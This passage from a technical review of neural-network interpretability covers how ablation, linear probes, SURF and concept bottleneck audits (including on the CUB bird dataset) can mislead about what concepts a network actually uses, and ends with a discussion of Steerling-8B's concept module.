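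Redundancy can also hide a channel's role, as it did for B and C. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that redundant features made the network more robust to damage. It also reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

A large effect still doesn't show that the network uses the concept the channel is labeled with. If the snow channel also responds to white skies, removing it takes away both signals, and the drop for ski resorts could come from losing either one.

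Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, includes an intervention in the score itself. He examined ten CLIP neurons whose selectivity scores were all close to 1, so selectivity barely distinguished them. He measured how far CLIP's final image vector moved, relative to its length, when he set each neuron's activation to zero and when he doubled it. He then averaged this causal score with scores for selectivity, robustness to image changes and human recognition of the concept. The average varied much more between neurons than selectivity did. But a neuron with no effect on the output could still score 0.75 out of 1 if its other three scores were perfect, so the causal score is more informative on its own.

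### Probes that learn the background

A linear classifier trained on a whole layer, often called a probe, avoids the search for a single matching channel. Even if a probe detects cars accurately, its direction in activation space may not represent cars. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested whether accurate probes represent their concepts, using 148 objects from Broden and a late layer of a ResNet-50.

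They first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected images without the object that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the object. Although the second probe was trained without any labelled examples of the object, it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

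Some of that 74% may come from missing labels, since a Broden image without the label "car" can still contain a car. But visualisations show that the ordinary probes respond to surroundings. The car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the building probe often relied on an upper corner of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to detect this:

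- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after replacing the background of each test image with one that doesn't contain the concept.
- The segmentation score divides the probe's output into contributions from each position and takes the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the concept mask.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's output changes when one flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces the background.

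They compared ordinary probes with probes trained to reproduce the concept mask. A pooled probe gives each channel the same weight at every position.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| trained on masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
| trained on masks, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |

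So the most accurate probe is not the best at finding the object against a new background. But all hard accuracies are low, and the network itself may recognise objects less well when they are pasted onto random backgrounds, because they look unnatural. The segmentation score also needs a baseline, because a probe with equal contributions everywhere would get a score equal to the object's share of the image, which could be close to 0.16 for large objects.

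A more serious problem with robustness is that a random direction can score close to the maximum of 1. Robustness is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the change in activations. In a layer with 100,000 activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change, so it would score about 0.997, higher than all but one of the published scores. Robustness is therefore useful only for a probe that already detects its concept.

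Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested whether the direction for "dog" affects the output. Moving the activations slightly in that direction raised the predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. Several late layers showed no clear effect on dog breeds, even though probe accuracy usually rises with depth. IoU partly accounts for the problem with backgrounds, since firing on the road next to a car lowers a channel's score, but it doesn't account for channel A's zero weight.

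### How much of the output the concepts explain

Another approach is to calculate the output from the concepts alone and compare it with the real output. Kumar and Ahuja's Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) does this for the last layer of a network. An explanation supplies K concepts for each class i, with an activation z_k for the image and an importance α_ik. The predicted score for the class is

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik · z_k

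SURF then measures the average error in the scores of all classes. It also converts the scores into probabilities and computes half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the explanation's, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Suppose the network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and "bus" 0.1, while the explanation gives "car" 0.4, "bus" 0.3 and "tram" 0.3. Both give "car" the highest probability, but the error is ½ · (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5.

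A sensible faithfulness measure should give worse scores as the explanation becomes more random. Kumar and Ahuja compared SURF with two older measures, one of which trains a small neural network to connect the concepts to the output. The table gives the errors in the probabilities.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last layer's own weights | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
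| random importances | 0.86 | 0 | 0.87 |
| random importances and concepts | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

ICE's measure ignores the importances, so it doesn't detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure gives the fully random explanation the best score. The test favours SURF somewhat, because SURF has the same linear form as the layer that serves as the perfect explanation, but the failures of the other two measures are real.

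Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven methods that find concepts without labels. With five concepts per class on a ResNet-50, the sparse autoencoder was the most faithful, with an error of 0.20. ICE's explanations predicted the network's top answer 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.63, so they usually reproduced the answer but not how strongly the network favoured it. Channel A would get no credit under SURF because its importance is zero. SURF doesn't measure whether a person can understand the concepts, and it currently works only on the last layer.

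### Where the accuracy of a concept bottleneck comes from

A concept bottleneck model first predicts scores for labelled concepts and then predicts the answer from those scores, which seems to guarantee that the network uses its concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined such models on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The usual 112 concepts describe features such as beak shape and wing colour.

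Classifiers trained to predict the species from the human annotations of each photograph, without the image, reached at most 37.5% accuracy. A standard concept bottleneck reached 72.6%, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by several numbers, reached 76.9%. The annotations are noisy and record only yes or no, so an image model could legitimately do better than 37.5%, but a gap this large still needs an explanation.

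Networks can predict a bird's features without detecting them in the photograph, largely because of the training labels. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote, even when a labelled part such as the tail is out of view. These labels agree with the annotations of the individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model that predicted only visible features would therefore match the labels about 82% of the time, whereas the tested models matched them 95% of the time. The easiest way to reach 95% is to recognise the species and predict its typical features.

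The models can also bypass the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. For the concept embedding model, the classifier reached 69.7% accuracy, 7.2 points below the model's own. With labels for individual photographs, the gap grew to 15.3 points. The missing information was in the model's internal vectors, which the scores don't show.

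They then limited how much of the image each score could depend on. These models learned only the concepts, from species-level labels, and a linear classifier again predicted the species from their scores:

| Area each score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| whole image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
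| patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Saralajew and colleagues compare the 43% with the 37.5% from human annotations and conclude that local scores carry about as much species information as the annotations. But the two figures are based on different kinds of label, and with labels for individual photographs the local model reached only 25%. Smaller patches also made the concepts harder to recognise, so some of the lost accuracy was legitimate.

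Even the local model often used the wrong part of the bird. With species-level labels, it predicted many body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is especially useful for recognising the species. It did this less with labels for individual photographs.

One way to intervene on the image is to blur the relevant body part. This lowered the local model's concept score by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.36 more than blurring a random area did. In the concept embedding model, the score fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone checking that model's concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the changed predictions.

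### A language model with built-in concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built a library of over 33,000 concepts and inserted a concept module just before the layer that chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). The module adds up contributions from concept directions and a remainder, so each possible token's score splits exactly into these parts. A concept direction that, like channel A, has no effect on a token contributes nothing to its score.

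In tests of their own models, Madsen and colleagues report that the share of the prediction that passes through concepts instead of the remainder rises with training computation. The tests covered three orders of magnitude of computation. The loss in performance was small and did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

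Such a share needs a precise definition because contributions can cancel. If concepts add 3 to a token's score and the remainder subtracts 2, the concepts supply 300% of the final score but 60% of the total contributions when signs are ignored. The model also has representations for unknown concepts, so a high share is easier to interpret if it covers only concepts with a human label. Even if the contributions add up exactly to the score, a direction labelled "sarcasm" may also represent other things. In the bird models, for example, a score with the right label can still depend on something else.

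### Training a network to score well

These problems could get worse if developers trained networks to raise an alignment score. The whole-image model in the table above is close to such a case because it was trained only to match the concept labels. It had the highest concept accuracy, but its scores also contained the most species information. Adding the species task to the 33-pixel model's training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Training on the species task can therefore add extra information to the scores, but so can training on the concept labels alone.

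AUiC would not rule this out, since the leaky wheel unit, whose exact value also reveals whether a vehicle is red, would contribute the maximum to the score. If later layers used the colour to recognise fire engines, ablating the unit would make fire engines harder to recognise, which would seem to confirm that the network recognises them by their wheels. Replacing the unit's values with 0s and 1s would expose the mistake, because fire engines would become harder to recognise even though the information about wheels was intact.

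Saralajew and colleagues similarly rounded the concept scores of the embedding model to yes or no. With labels for individual photographs, rounding reduced the linear classifier's species accuracy from 52% to 39%. With species-level labels, it made almost no difference, because rounding removes only the information hidden in the exact scores, and a pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify a species.

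A developer could raise AUiC without changing the network's predictions. Suppose they doubled the width of PSPNet's middle layer by adding channels that are trained on the labels and not connected to later layers. If each new channel contributed 0.6, AUiC on the Cityscapes classes would rise from about 0.05 to 0.325.

Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage of extra information may be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, provided it stays in the right place. A bird model limited to 112 listed features couldn't use any other visible differences between species. The extra information becomes a problem when it sits in a channel labelled "curved beak" and a person tries to correct the model by changing that channel's value.

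### Alignment as a way to find candidates

Alignment scores can still help decide what to test. The layer that Bau and colleagues studied has 512 channels, and there are about 2.8 billion ways to remove four of them. Someone who suspects that the network recognises ski resorts by their snow can start by removing the channels that match "snow". Ablation alone would show that a channel matters for recognising youth hostels, but the label "bed" provides a possible reason, which researchers can check by covering the beds in the photographs.

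The best evidence that labels can lead to the right channels comes from a generative adversarial network, a model that produces images, so one can see directly whether the concept changes. Bau and colleagues removed 20 channels associated with trees from a network that generates pictures of churches, and more than half of the tree pixels disappeared. The network left other objects intact and filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door channels added a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree, so the effect of these channels also depends on the surroundings.

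Researchers can find important units without an alignment score. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights, which requires no labels, predicted both overall damage and damage to the worst-hit class. An alignment score adds a guess about the unit's role. A search that starts from labels will miss important units with no good match. In Bau and colleagues' network, the channels that mattered to only one scene tended to have low IoUs, so someone investigating that scene would need to test the poorly matched channels too.
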